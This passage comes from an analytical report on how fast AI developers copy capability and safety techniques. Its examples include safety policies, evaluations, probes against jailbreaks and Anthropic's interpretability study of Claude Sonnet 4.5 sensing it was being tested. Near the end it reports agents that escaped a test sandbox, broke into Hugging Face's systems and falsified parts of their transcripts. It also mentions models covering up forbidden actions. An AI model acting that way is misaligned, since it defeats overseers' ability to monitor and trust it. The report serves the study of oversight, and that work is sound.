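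Distilling a model takes little data by the industry's standards. Ho estimates that about 4 billion tokens (words or parts of words) were enough to distil R1, and that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from conversations with Claude. Anthropic has accused MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot of training on Claude's answers. The US government's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, made a similar accusation against Moonshot, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

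Analysts disagree about how much of the catching up distillation explains. Ho thinks it is the most useful of the shortcuts and could let a developer reach similar results with several times less computing power, but probably not ten times less. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Interconnects considers distillation a minor factor for GLM-5.3. Z.ai used the same base model as for GLM-5.2 and attributed the improvement to longer training on more varied practice tasks. A company accused of copying has reason to say that, but a model does have to learn by trial and error to reason well across many kinds of task, and a rival can't get that training, or the software to run it at scale, from another model's answers.

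*Knowing that something works* may be enough to get a rival started. After one runner broke the four-minute mile, others soon did too, and Ho suggests that AI developers react to breakthroughs in the same way. Many research ideas fail, so a company can't afford to pursue all of them at full scale. Once a competitor has a successful product, the company knows which idea to fund. This is much like Horowitz's demonstration point, except that a rival can try the new product itself by buying a subscription.

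### How long do secrets last?

One view is that AI developers have few algorithmic secrets that last. The steady gap supports this view, because open-weight developers have stayed within several months of the leaders since 2023 with far less computing power. That would be difficult if the leaders kept accumulating important methods that nobody else could work out. The case is stronger because some of those months go to training. Ho supposes that a new training run takes about three months even for a company that already knows exactly what to do. A rival that releases a comparable model five months after the leader has therefore had only about two months to work out the method, unless it started before the leader's release.

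The history of o1 is the best evidence that capability techniques can spread slowly. If Q* was its forerunner, OpenAI kept a very valuable method from its competitors for most of a year, even though the industry is full of gossip and newspapers were writing about it. About 14 months passed between the first reports of Q* and the full release of a rival model, DeepSeek's R1. Followers also can't copy everything they need. According to Epoch AI, MiniMax and Z.ai still use much more computing power on experiments than on their final training runs. Much of that experimentation would be unnecessary if the leaders' methods were freely available. Research on absorptive capacity would also lead one to expect followers to need many experiments of their own.

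The record is also biased because outsiders learn only about secrets that eventually came out. A small improvement to training data that a developer has kept secret for three years wouldn't appear in any list of dates, and there may be many such improvements.

The two views are easier to reconcile if we separate knowing that a method works from knowing the details. The fact that it works seems to stay private until its owner sells something made with it, and then rivals learn it almost at once. The details can stay secret longer, but a rival with good researchers often finds its own way to a similar result. On this reading, OpenAI's decision to release o1 did more to end the secret than any leak. Releasing a product may not show rivals that a safety technique works if customers can't see its benefits.

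## How fast do safety evaluations, and the policies that require them, spread?

The spread of safety evaluations is easier to date than that of most safety techniques, because many developers publish a frontier safety policy and some report test results with each new model.

### From one policy to twelve

METR proposed frontier safety policies in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one that September. These policies mostly consist of if-then promises. If tests show that a model could help a novice make a biological weapon, for example, the developer must have certain protections in place before releasing it. OpenAI published its version in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024.

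At a summit in Seoul later that May, sixteen companies promised to publish such a policy by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Four more later made the same promise. Twelve of the twenty had published one by December 2025, according to that month's edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

| Developer | First policy | Time since Anthropic's |
|---|---|---|
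| Anthropic | September 2023 | – |
| OpenAI | December 2023 | 3 months |
| Google DeepMind | May 2024 | 8 months |
| Naver (South Korea), Magic (US) | Mid-2024 | 9–11 months |
| Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Cohere (Canada), G42 (UAE), xAI (as a draft) | February 2025 | 17 months |
| Nvidia | By March 2025 | At most 18 months |

Anthropic had 19 potential followers among the signatories. Within 27 months, 11 of them (58 percent) had published, taking just under 14 months on average. The median for all 19 is 17 months, and it will stay the same whether or not the other eight publish, because more than half already have.

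Seven of the 11 published their policies in the weeks around the Paris summit. METR's March 2025 edition lists the same twelve companies as the December one, so no company joined in the nine months between. Most of these companies seem to have been meeting a public deadline, not copying a method because it had proved useful. Without the promise in Seoul, the median lag would probably have been longer.

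According to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, six signatories had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Z.ai, which signed under its old name, Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on devices such as phones.

The total for December 2026 is less certain. The Future of Life Institute found that Mistral and Z.ai still had no policy in June 2026, 16 months after the deadline. That puts the June total between 12 and 18, and any company without a policy then could have published one since. DeepSeek and Alibaba, which made no promise in Seoul, had no policy either.

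Companies may lack a policy for reasons other than being unable to write one. Chinese developers may make fewer voluntary promises partly because they follow government rules and standards. Mistral, which received a failing grade from the institute, told Axios that the institute's approach penalises open-weight developers and that businesses using Mistral's models can add the safety controls they need (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*).

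Safety policies spread more slowly than reasoning models did among the same seven developers. Five of OpenAI's six rivals released a reasoning model within nine months of o1-preview. Only two of Anthropic's six rivals, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, published a safety policy within nine months of Anthropic's. Writing a policy costs far less than training a reasoning model, so the difference can't be due to money.

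### What developers copied

METR checks each policy for nine elements, such as the levels of ability that trigger extra protection and the conditions for halting development. In March 2025 the twelve policies together had 84 of a possible 108 elements, and by December they had 89. Most of the additions came from companies that had published their policies late. xAI and Nvidia, for instance, added plans for oversight.

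The lists of dangers also changed between the two editions. Anthropic added cyberattacks, and Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation. OpenAI dropped persuasion, which is similar to harmful manipulation.

METR's count records only whether an element is present. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* grades the same twelve companies' policies against 65 criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34 percent, and the median was 18 percent. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54 percent, so even Anthropic could have gained 20 percentage points by adopting what other companies already did.

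| Part of the policy | Median score | Best practice from all twelve combined |
|---|---|---|
| Governing risk | 20% | 75% |
| Treating risk | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risk | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing risk | 17% | 39% |

The gap is widest for governance, meaning who makes decisions and who can challenge them. Ten of the twelve companies scored at least 50 percent on their procedures for deciding whether to go ahead with a model. But eight had no executive responsible for risk, and seven had no internal audit of their risk management. Companies had copied decision procedures much more than roles for people who could challenge the decisions, which fits the prediction that techniques requiring reorganisation spread late or only on paper.

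There is less support for the prediction that younger organisations adopt such techniques sooner. Microsoft, founded in 1975, scored 25 percent on governance, ahead of xAI with 16, Magic with 10 and Cohere with 7. Google DeepMind scored 12 percent and Meta 15, about the same as xAI. Two other young companies, Mistral and DeepSeek, had no policy to grade. The scores rate only written policies, so a company with good habits and a vague policy would score badly.

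### When developers first reported dangerous-capability tests

Some developers tested for these dangers before they had a policy. OpenAI's March 2023 report on GPT-4 described experts testing whether the model could help with biological weapons and cyberattacks. The table gives the earliest clear public report of each kind of test. The last column includes only tests designed to look for deception.

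| Developer | Biological weapons | Cyberattacks | Deceptive behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | March 2023 | March 2023 | September 2024 |
| Anthropic | July 2023 | March 2024 | October 2024 |
| Google DeepMind | By spring 2025 | March 2024 | March 2024 |
| Meta | July 2024 | December 2023 | By June 2026 |
| xAI | August 2025 | August 2025 | August 2025 |
| DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba, Mistral | None found by June 2026 | None found by June 2026 | None found by June 2026 |

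The date for Google DeepMind's biological tests is the latest possible date. It comes from *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), which compares reports that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic published that spring. The date for Meta's deception tests and the last row come from the Future of Life Institute, which looked only at each company's flagship model at the time.

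Meta first reported evaluations for cyberattacks 9 months after OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind 12 months after, and xAI 29 months after. xAI didn't release a model until November 2023, and its lag is 21 months if counted from then. The other four developers had still not reported any 39 months after OpenAI.

The shorter lags may not involve copying. Anthropic said its July 2023 results on biological weapons came from six months of work with experts, so that work probably began before OpenAI published anything.

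Z.ai may have been able to run such tests. It reported that its GLM-5 model scored 43.2 percent on CyberGym, a public test of how well models find flaws in real software. Anthropic uses CyberGym to assess how dangerous its models are, but Z.ai presented the score as a measure of skill, so the test had spread without its use as a safety evaluation.

Rivals that use the same safety tests often get them from an outside group. Four developers (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI) use virology questions from SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks. Anthropic, Meta and xAI use Cybench, a set of hacking challenges from researchers at Stanford. At least one test has clearly passed between competitors. Meta uses MLE-bench, which OpenAI made to measure skill at machine learning.

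Cheap published tests seem to spread further than expensive ones, as predicted. xAI relies heavily on published question sets, while few developers run uplift studies as controlled trials. Anthropic ran one for Claude Opus 4.6 but not for Opus 4.7, and OpenAI hasn't mentioned one since its report on GPT-5. An outside laboratory included Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in such a trial, but Google DeepMind didn't report one for Gemini 3.1 Pro. These three companies have tried uplift trials but haven't made them routine. The institute found no such trials at the other six developers.

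At a few companies, test results affect which safeguards a model must have. Meta found that Muse Spark, without safeguards, reached the company's "high risk" threshold for chemical and biological weapons. It judged the model fit for release only after adding safeguards. Anthropic also required stronger safeguards for Opus 4.7 because of the model's results on biological tests.

### Capability scores and safety scores

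Developers report capability tests much more consistently. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) looks at seven well-known models, one from each of seven developers, and records which of nine capability benchmarks and nine safety benchmarks the developers reported. (A benchmark is a fixed test that anyone can use to compare models.)

| Model | Capability benchmarks reported | Safety benchmarks reported |
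|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 8 | 1 |
| Gemini 3 | 8 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 | 3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 6 | 0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 3 | 0 |
| Mistral 3 Large | 3 | 1 |
| Grok 4.1 | 0 | 0 |

Six of the seven developers reported at least one capability benchmark, and three reported at least one safety benchmark. Together, the seven reported 36 of 63 possible capability results and 5 of 63 possible safety results.

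The safety figure is too low. According to the Future of Life Institute, xAI's report on Grok 4.1 includes results for Cybench and WMDP, a test of knowledge useful for making weapons. Both are among the nine safety benchmarks that Stanford HAI looked for. Adding these results brings the totals to four developers and seven results, which is still only 11 percent.

Stanford HAI also warns that an empty cell doesn't mean a developer ran no safety tests. Google DeepMind has no safety results in this table, although it tests its models for several dangers using its own methods. The practice of using the same safety tests as other developers hasn't spread. Customers compare models on capability benchmarks, so a developer that leaves one out may look as if it is hiding a poor score, but few customers compare models on safety.

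### Shared tools and tests of rivals' models

In May 2024 the British government's AI institute released Inspect, free software for running evaluations. An evaluator can write a test once and run it on models from different developers. Anthropic released Petri, which builds on Inspect, in October 2025. In Petri, a researcher describes a situation, such as an employee discovering fraud, and one AI model acts it out with the model under test. Another model scores the conversation for signs of deception or other bad behaviour.

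Anthropic first tried Petri on 14 models, including some from competitors. The public can therefore learn how a rival's models behave even if the rival doesn't adopt the tool. Free software leaves little trace of who uses it, so outsiders can't easily tell how long a competitor took to start using Inspect or Petri.

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models with some of the usual safeguards relaxed. Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than Anthropic's models to help with simulated misuse, but that o3 behaved at least as well as Anthropic's models overall. OpenAI found that Claude models declined to answer up to 70 percent of the questions in one test of factual accuracy, while OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini answered more but also made more mistakes.

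The exercise showed that competitors can test each other's models without revealing how they train them. It is weaker evidence that evaluation methods spread, because a company can learn from a rival's results without adopting the rival's tests.

Outside evaluators can carry methods between developers. METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 that September, according to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. An evaluator that works with both companies can use what it learns at one to design better tests for the other, provided it keeps each company's confidential information private. OpenAI published some of its experience in *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), which could give outsiders know-how that would otherwise stay inside the company.

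Testing a finished model reveals little about how a developer uses AI internally. In an embedded assessment, independent evaluators get access to a company's staff, documents and internal systems, similar to an employee's. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) dates the first one, by METR, to March 2026. By September, the heads of Anthropic, xAI, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft had called for such assessments.

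Only the announcement has spread quickly. More than 100 people signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter asking companies to let evaluators keep full control over what they write. In the 2025 grading of the twelve safety policies, every company had scored zero on whether it promised not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings. If companies accept evaluators but not this condition, the public may learn only the results that suit the companies.

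### Do developers act on what evaluators find?

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues that outsiders lack reliable ways to check developers' claims about safety. It is also hard to tell whether developers act on the problems outsiders find. *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, by Casper, Singh, Kamachee and Raedler (Belfer Center, November 2026), looks for public evidence of whether they do.

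They collected 449 reports that governments' AI institutes, academics and evaluation organisations had published between March 2023 and August 2026. These contained 1,120 separate findings. The researchers then narrowed them down:

- 211 were bad news about an identifiable model or developer and described a possible hazard under developers' own safety policies.
- 179 met the study's criteria for a significant risk.
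- 154 of those 179, or 86 percent, had no specific and proportionate response that the company had documented in public.

The study counted a response only if a company took a specific step, such as changing the model, adding a safeguard or restricting access, then described it publicly and explicitly linked it to the finding. If a developer read about a way round its filter and fixed it the next day without mentioning the report, the study would record no response.

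Developers have ordinary reasons for such silence. Describing a fix can help attackers find the next weakness, and a company facing a lawsuit may not want to admit that its model was unsafe. A developer may also fix many problems at once in its next model without listing where it heard about each one. Evaluators often warn a company before they publish, so some fixes may be in place by the time the report comes out. In other cases the company may have disagreed with the finding.

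If the documented responses were genuine, the 86 percent is therefore an upper limit on how often developers did nothing specific and proportionate. To have acted on more than half of the 179 findings, developers would need to have quietly dealt with at least 65 of the 154 silent cases, or 42 percent. That is possible, but outsiders cannot check it. The study is stronger evidence that developers rarely explain what they do about findings than that they do nothing.

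Policymakers responded to 40 of the 211 findings, but only once with a binding measure, so developers faced little outside pressure to explain themselves. Developers may also take their own tests more seriously than other people's, since internal results led Meta and Anthropic to add protections.

### Weaker promises spread too

Developers can copy each other's exemptions as well as their safeguards. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause on their own if their models became too dangerous. Axios notes that the institute has long campaigned for strong action on AI risk and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. Readers who discount the reviewers' harsh language can still check the reported changes against the companies' published policies.

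Some policies let a developer relax its safeguards if a competitor is less careful. The version of Anthropic's policy that METR dates to October 2024 allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a rival reached a dangerous level of capability without equivalent protections. Anthropic reasoned that it would then add little to a risk that already existed.

OpenAI added a similar clause six months later, in April 2025. Before using it, OpenAI would have to confirm that the risk had really changed, announce the adjustment and judge that it didn't meaningfully increase the danger. It also promised to keep its safeguards "at a more protective level". Google DeepMind had made a related argument in its February 2025 policy, that one company's precautions do much less good if others don't take them.

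Six months is about the median lag for reasoning models and much shorter than the 17 months for safety policies. But the six-month figure comes from one pair of dates, and OpenAI may have come up with its clause independently.

In version 3.0 of its policy, in February 2026, Anthropic decided it would no longer hold back models on its own. The company argued that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace for the whole industry, and those that paused would fall behind and lose their ability to do useful safety research. Like the argument that safety research can help careless developers win, this depends on careless developers being much more dangerous than careful ones.

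Meta's 2025 policy defines danger partly by whether a model would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out a catastrophic attack. The reasoning seems to be that a model adds little risk if attackers can get the same help elsewhere. But once a rival releases a model with a dangerous ability, a Meta model with the same ability no longer enables the attack uniquely. If several companies use this kind of test, one careless release can lower the standard for all of them.

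A fixed baseline avoids that problem. Under its 2025 policy, OpenAI assesses how much a model helps a novice make a known biological or chemical weapon compared with the tools available in 2021. A rival's new model can't change that baseline, although OpenAI can still use the policy's other clause to adjust the safeguards it requires.

More recently, companies have offered to pause together. Within days of each other in 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed having the option to slow or pause development. Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, has said he would support a pause. According to the Future of Life Institute, these offers apply only if well-funded developers in several countries, including the United States and China, stop at the same time and can verify that the others have stopped.

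Such a condition makes sense if a pause protects people only when everyone joins. But the companies haven't said what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would decide, so each can support a pause in principle without having to prepare for one.

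## How fast do interpretability tools spread?

Interpretability tools have spread much faster between research teams than into release decisions and products. Rival research teams took up the best-known tool, the sparse autoencoder, within about eight months. The leading developers took about two years more to use any interpretability tool in a release decision or a live product, and the tool Google put into its products was much simpler than a sparse autoencoder.

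### Two ways to read a model's internal activity

At each layer, a language model turns every token into a list of thousands of numbers called activations. These numbers hold what the model has computed so far, but a person can't read them. Each position in the list often seems to represent several unrelated things. In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata recalls the most famous example, a unit in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation is that a network has more concepts to represent than units, so it spreads each concept over many units.

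A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that researchers train to undo this mixing. Its first half converts a list of activations, $x$, into a longer list of feature strengths, $f(x)$, nearly all of them zero. Its second half uses only those features to rebuild the original list as $\hat{x}$. Training minimises this loss:

$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i |f_i(x)|$$

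The first term is the squared difference between the original list and the rebuilt one, so it penalises lost information. The second term adds up the strengths of all the features, so it penalises long descriptions. The number $\lambda$ sets how much accuracy to give up for a shorter description.

Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.1, and three features with strengths 4, 2 and 1 rebuild the list with a squared error of 0.50. The loss is 0.50 + 0.1 × 7 = 1.20. Dropping the weakest feature raises the error to 0.55 but lowers the loss to 0.55 + 0.1 × 6 = 1.15, so training favours using only two features. Researchers then label each feature, for example as "legal language", by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly.

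A linear probe starts from something that researchers already want to detect. They collect activations from harmful and harmless requests, for example, and fit one weight to each number in the list:

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot x + b)$$

Here $w$ contains the weights, $b$ is a constant and $\sigma$ converts the result to a score between 0 and 1. If the score passes a threshold, the system can block the request or alert someone. An autoencoder may find features that nobody thought to look for, while a probe is limited by the quality of its labelled examples. But a probe needs very little extra computation, because the model computes the activations anyway.

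### From one research team to the next

Two groups published work on sparse autoencoders for language models within weeks of each other in 2023. A small group outside the big developers, led by Hoagy Cunningham, published in September, and Anthropic in October. Both probably had the work well under way before either published, so this looks like independent invention.

On 19 April 2024, Google DeepMind's interpretability team listed scaling sparse autoencoders to larger models as one of its two main goals, and said Anthropic's monthly updates had inspired its report. OpenAI published an autoencoder for GPT-4 that June. The DeepMind report and OpenAI's autoencoder came about six and eight months after Anthropic's paper, close to the median lag of six months for reasoning models.

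The followers also changed the method they copied. The penalty in the second term of the loss pushes the autoencoder to understate the strength of every feature, including those it needs. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues at Google DeepMind fixed this in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* by separating the choice of features from the estimate of their strength. OpenAI dropped the penalty and kept a fixed number of the strongest features. Both teams improved the method within months, so they must already have understood it well.

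At least two of Anthropic's six main rivals had therefore taken up sparse autoencoders within nine months, the same number as for safety policies. The number could be higher, because any early work at Meta, xAI, Mistral or DeepSeek is harder to date. The three developers that moved first have also published the most safety papers, by the Future of Life Institute's count. This fits the prediction that developers with their own safety research copy complex techniques sooner, although a strong interest in safety could explain both the research and the early adoption.

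Open releases spread the method further. In 2024, Google DeepMind published Gemma Scope, a large set of autoencoders for its open-weight Gemma 2 models. That October, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai released a set for one of Meta's Llama models. The know-how had therefore reached China, though the university's release doesn't show that any Chinese developer was using it.

### Why Google DeepMind cut back

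By 2025, Google DeepMind's team had put a lot of work into sparse autoencoders without knowing whether they were useful. Nobody has a list of a model's true features to check the results against. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues therefore tested them on detecting harmful intent in a user's request, a practical task that simpler methods could also attempt.

They trained their detectors on 4,046 examples. Some harmful requests included jailbreaks, and some harmless ones looked harmful, such as a request to count the words in a dangerous instruction. The main test used a separate set of 3,850 examples with different sources and unfamiliar jailbreaks. The team expected autoencoders to do well on it because a detector built from a few meaningful features should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns in its training data.

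The results went the other way:

- Ordinary linear probes were nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar examples.
- A detector using a single autoencoder feature couldn't even fit the training data.
- Detectors using about 20 features fitted the training data but did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar examples.
- Further training of the autoencoders on chat data closed only about half the gap.

Probes also did worse when the team trained them on the autoencoder's reconstructed activations instead of the originals, which suggests that the autoencoder lost information needed for the task.

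The comparison was slightly unfair to the autoencoders, because they had helped the team find accidental differences in the data, such as prompts ending in brackets. The team removed these differences before testing, and the linear probes might otherwise have relied on them. It's also possible that the model has no single concept of harmful intent for an autoencoder to find. Smith and colleagues didn't think the experiment alone justified a change of direction. But other groups had reported similarly disappointing results when they tried to steer models or remove knowledge from them, so the team set aside basic research on autoencoders. It kept them for tasks such as investigating unexplained failures.

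Google DeepMind tried sparse autoencoders early, tested them against a cheaper technique and preferred the cheaper one. Someone counting users of sparse autoencoders at the end of 2025 might have wrongly recorded the company as a non-adopter. A low share of adopters can mean that a technique failed to spread, or that it spread and then disappointed people.

Anthropic reached a different conclusion, and its *Circuits Updates* (2026), published that June, included a new kind of sparse autoencoder from its fellows programme. The two companies knew of much the same evidence, so they probably disagree about what the tool is for. Even if autoencoders make poor detectors, they can help researchers find explanations to investigate.

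### In the assessment of new models

Anthropic used interpretability in its assessment of Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025. According to the company's report, as summarised in the blog post *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026), the model misbehaved in none of 100 scenarios designed to tempt it, but in more than 80 percent of them it wrote that it suspected a test. Good behaviour is weaker evidence of how a model will act in real use if the model can tell it is being tested.

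The researchers looked for directions in the activations that seemed to represent this suspicion. They found some by comparing activations for phrases like "the following is a fictional scenario" and "the following is a real scenario". When they suppressed those directions, the model mentioned tests less often, and in some settings it misbehaved in up to 8 or 9 percent of scenarios. In most settings the rate was between 0 and 5 percent, and changing random directions had no such effect. Even the highest rate was no higher than the previous model's, which was about 11 percent, but the ordinary test's rate of zero had been too reassuring.

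A rival developer soon took notice of this work. In December 2025 Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind began a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, with it as one of the cases that had influenced him. His team had just announced, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, that it was moving from reverse-engineering whole models to solving practical problems. The talk is unusually direct evidence of one developer learning from another. It shows that a view of which research is worthwhile spread, but not that Google DeepMind began to assess its own models in the same way.

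In early 2026 Anthropic added a tool that turns activations into ordinary text, described in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026). One copy of the model writes a description of a list of activations, and a second copy tries to rebuild the list from the description alone. Both get a reward when the rebuilt list is close to the original, so the description has to contain information about the activations.

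That training doesn't reward descriptions for being true or easy to understand. The researchers found that the descriptions became more informative anyway, and they checked their main findings by other methods. In the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the tool revealed cases where the model had registered that it was being tested but didn't mention this in its output.

### On live products

Google's Gemini is the best-documented case of interpretability in a live product. In January 2026, Kramár, Engels and colleagues reported in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that their findings had guided the use of probes against cyberattacks in public versions of Gemini. Several of them had also worked on the 2025 study of autoencoders, which recommended linear probes for monitoring that takes little compute.

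The linear probe is credited to a 2016 paper, so it took about ten years to reach this product. There were few chatbots to monitor before late 2022, so most of that delay wasn't caused by slow diffusion. The simple version of the probe also wasn't ready for this use. It averages its score over every token, so a short harmful request in a very long prompt hardly changes the result. If 20 tokens score 5 and the other 900,000 score −1, the average is still almost −1.

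Anthropic's researchers had suggested using the highest value of a moving average instead. Google DeepMind tried this and found that it caught nearly all attacks in long prompts but also flagged 13.6 percent of harmless long prompts. The design Google DeepMind chose uses the highest score in any stretch of ten tokens and gives more weight to the tokens that matter most. The table compares this design with the simple probe and with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model used to classify each prompt.

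| Error | Simple linear probe | Chosen probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short attacks missed | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attacks in very long prompts missed | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Attacks built up over several messages missed | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Known jailbreaks missed | 70.5% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Attacks that an AI model had disguised missed | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |
| Ordinary short prompts wrongly flagged | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% |

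The chosen probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as the language model, but it misses more than 40 percent of disguised attacks. An error rate of 0.7 percent would mean 7,000 false alarms in a million harmless requests. In the best arrangement, the probe handled clear cases and passed uncertain ones to the language model. This made fewer errors than Gemini 2.5 Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, though the margins of error overlap.

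Ten months later, a smaller American developer, Reflection AI, published a probe for its Beam model. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) adapted a training method from Anthropic and compared their probe with designs similar to those of Google DeepMind and OpenAI. This is a clear case of a safety technique passing between competitors through papers, and it counts somewhat against the prediction that such methods spread mainly when staff change employers.

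Reflection AI's probe caught 93.1 percent of harmful requests and actions in long sessions where an AI agent used tools, and wrongly flagged 5.4 percent of harmless sessions. A monitor that uses Moonshot's Kimi K3 to read the text caught 72.7 percent with the same calibration. The probe had an advantage because it was trained specifically on cyber misuse and Kimi K3 wasn't. On single requests, monitors that read text did better than the probe when only a few false alarms were acceptable.

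With one extra chip for the probe, the number of words Beam could produce per second fell by only 0.6 percent. When the researchers replayed recorded attacks that had got past Beam's other defences, the probe cut the share of all attempts that succeeded unnoticed from 8.27 to 0.56 percent. However, the attackers had never faced the probe, so they had no chance to adapt to it.

| Developer | First dated work on sparse autoencoders | First dated use of interpretability on a release or product |
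|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | October 2023 | September 2025, in assessing Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| Google DeepMind | April 2024 | January 2026, probes in Gemini |
| OpenAI | June 2024 | Uncertain; it published a probe design in 2026 |
| Reflection AI | None found | November 2026, a probe ready for use with Beam |

At both Anthropic and Google DeepMind, about two years passed between the research and a public account of its use. Either company may have started using the research earlier without announcing it.

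OpenAI's record suggests that strong interpretability research doesn't guarantee that a developer will use it in an emergency. In July 2026, AI agents running a cybersecurity test at OpenAI escaped their restricted environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Investigators relied on about 1,300 transcripts of what the agents had written. METR found that the agents had successfully falsified parts of roughly 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated, always on a small scale. Henry searched METR's 91-page report and found no mention of interpretability or activations, and OpenAI's own report didn't mention them either. Someone may have tried these tools without reporting it.

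### Anthropic's change of priorities

On 3 December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team announced a change much like the one at Google DeepMind a year earlier. The team used to focus on explaining a model's mechanisms completely, but now gives priority to work that should help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, alongside basic research on how models think and generalise (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*).

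One reason for developers to adopt interpretability tools is that reading a model's written reasoning may become less useful. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported a similar decline in monitors' ability to follow GPT-6 Astra's reasoning. Anthropic also needs to explain recent incidents in which its models attacked real systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions. These problems are now a visible threat, like the one that pushed navies to copy *Dreadnought*.

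Tools that turn activations into text are now the basis of monitors that Anthropic runs on its products. Lindsey judges that they aren't yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) similarly describes many monitoring techniques as new and their limits as poorly understood. So even at the developer that has used interpretability longest, these monitors support other safeguards rather than replace them.

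The year between the two announcements shouldn't count as an adoption lag. Lindsey describes a shift over the past year, so Anthropic's shift began around the time Google DeepMind announced its own. Both teams were also responding to the same problems.

### What helps and what gets in the way

Interpretability researchers share more than most people at competing companies. In January 2025, staff at Anthropic and Google DeepMind joined independent researchers to list the field's unsolved problems in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025). Anthropic has released the code for its text-producing tool, with trained versions for popular open models. Reflection AI has published instructions for adding its probe to two widely used programs for running models. Researchers without a large model of their own can practise on open-weight models.

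Researchers also move between organizations. Hoagy Cunningham, who led the outside group's 2023 paper, later led Anthropic's work on probes. Bilal Chughtai was at the non-profit Apollo Research when the list of problems came out and at Google DeepMind a year later. Jeff Wu, who had worked on OpenAI's autoencoder, was at Anthropic by January 2025. But Anthropic had sparse autoencoders before Wu arrived, so his move can't explain why it adopted them. Most of these moves added expertise to teams that already had plenty.

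The biggest practical obstacle is that these tools have to be fitted to each model. A company can put a filter that reads text in front of almost any model, but a probe's weights work only on activations from the model it was trained on. A rival can copy the training method but still has to collect its own examples. Reflection AI used more than a million labelled pieces of text, and its results were still improving as it added more. When Google DeepMind tried training a probe directly on very long prompts, the cost rose 22-fold.

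Outside researchers also can't see inside closed models. Open weights let them look inside a model in principle, but Kimi K3, for example, has 2.8 trillion parameters, as Henry points out, so examining it takes a lot of computing power. An evaluator who can only send questions to a model can run a published safety test but can't use a probe, so tests can start spreading sooner.

Developers also have reason to doubt that any particular tool will stay useful. Cammarata now argues that researchers misread the evidence for units that mix several concepts, and that they can understand most units directly, even in very large models. If so, much of the work on sparse autoencoders was unnecessary. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested single units as detectors of harmful text. The units needed no extra training and beat a keyword search, but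 they usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. A developer that waits to see which method works best may just be avoiding a large waste of effort.

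## How fast do safety training methods and safeguards spread?

Some safety training methods and safeguards have spread about as fast as capability techniques. Anthropic and Google released chatbots trained on human feedback within four months of ChatGPT. Three of Anthropic's rivals reported filters for dangerous biology within about seven months of Anthropic's first paper on such filters. Public documents that set out how a model should behave have spread much less, although anyone may copy them for free.

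### Learning from human preferences

Reinforcement learning from human feedback began partly as safety research. Some goals are easy to recognise but hard to write down, and a system that pursues a badly written goal can score well without doing what anyone wanted. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues let people define the goal by comparing pairs of video clips, each a second or two long. The team came from OpenAI and DeepMind (now Google DeepMind).

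The method has three steps:

1. People compare two outputs and pick the better one.
2. The developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict their choices. It gives each output a score, $r$.
3. The developer trains the original model to produce outputs with high scores, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from its earlier behaviour.

The reward model turns scores into predictions with this formula, where $P$ is the chance that a person prefers output A to output B:

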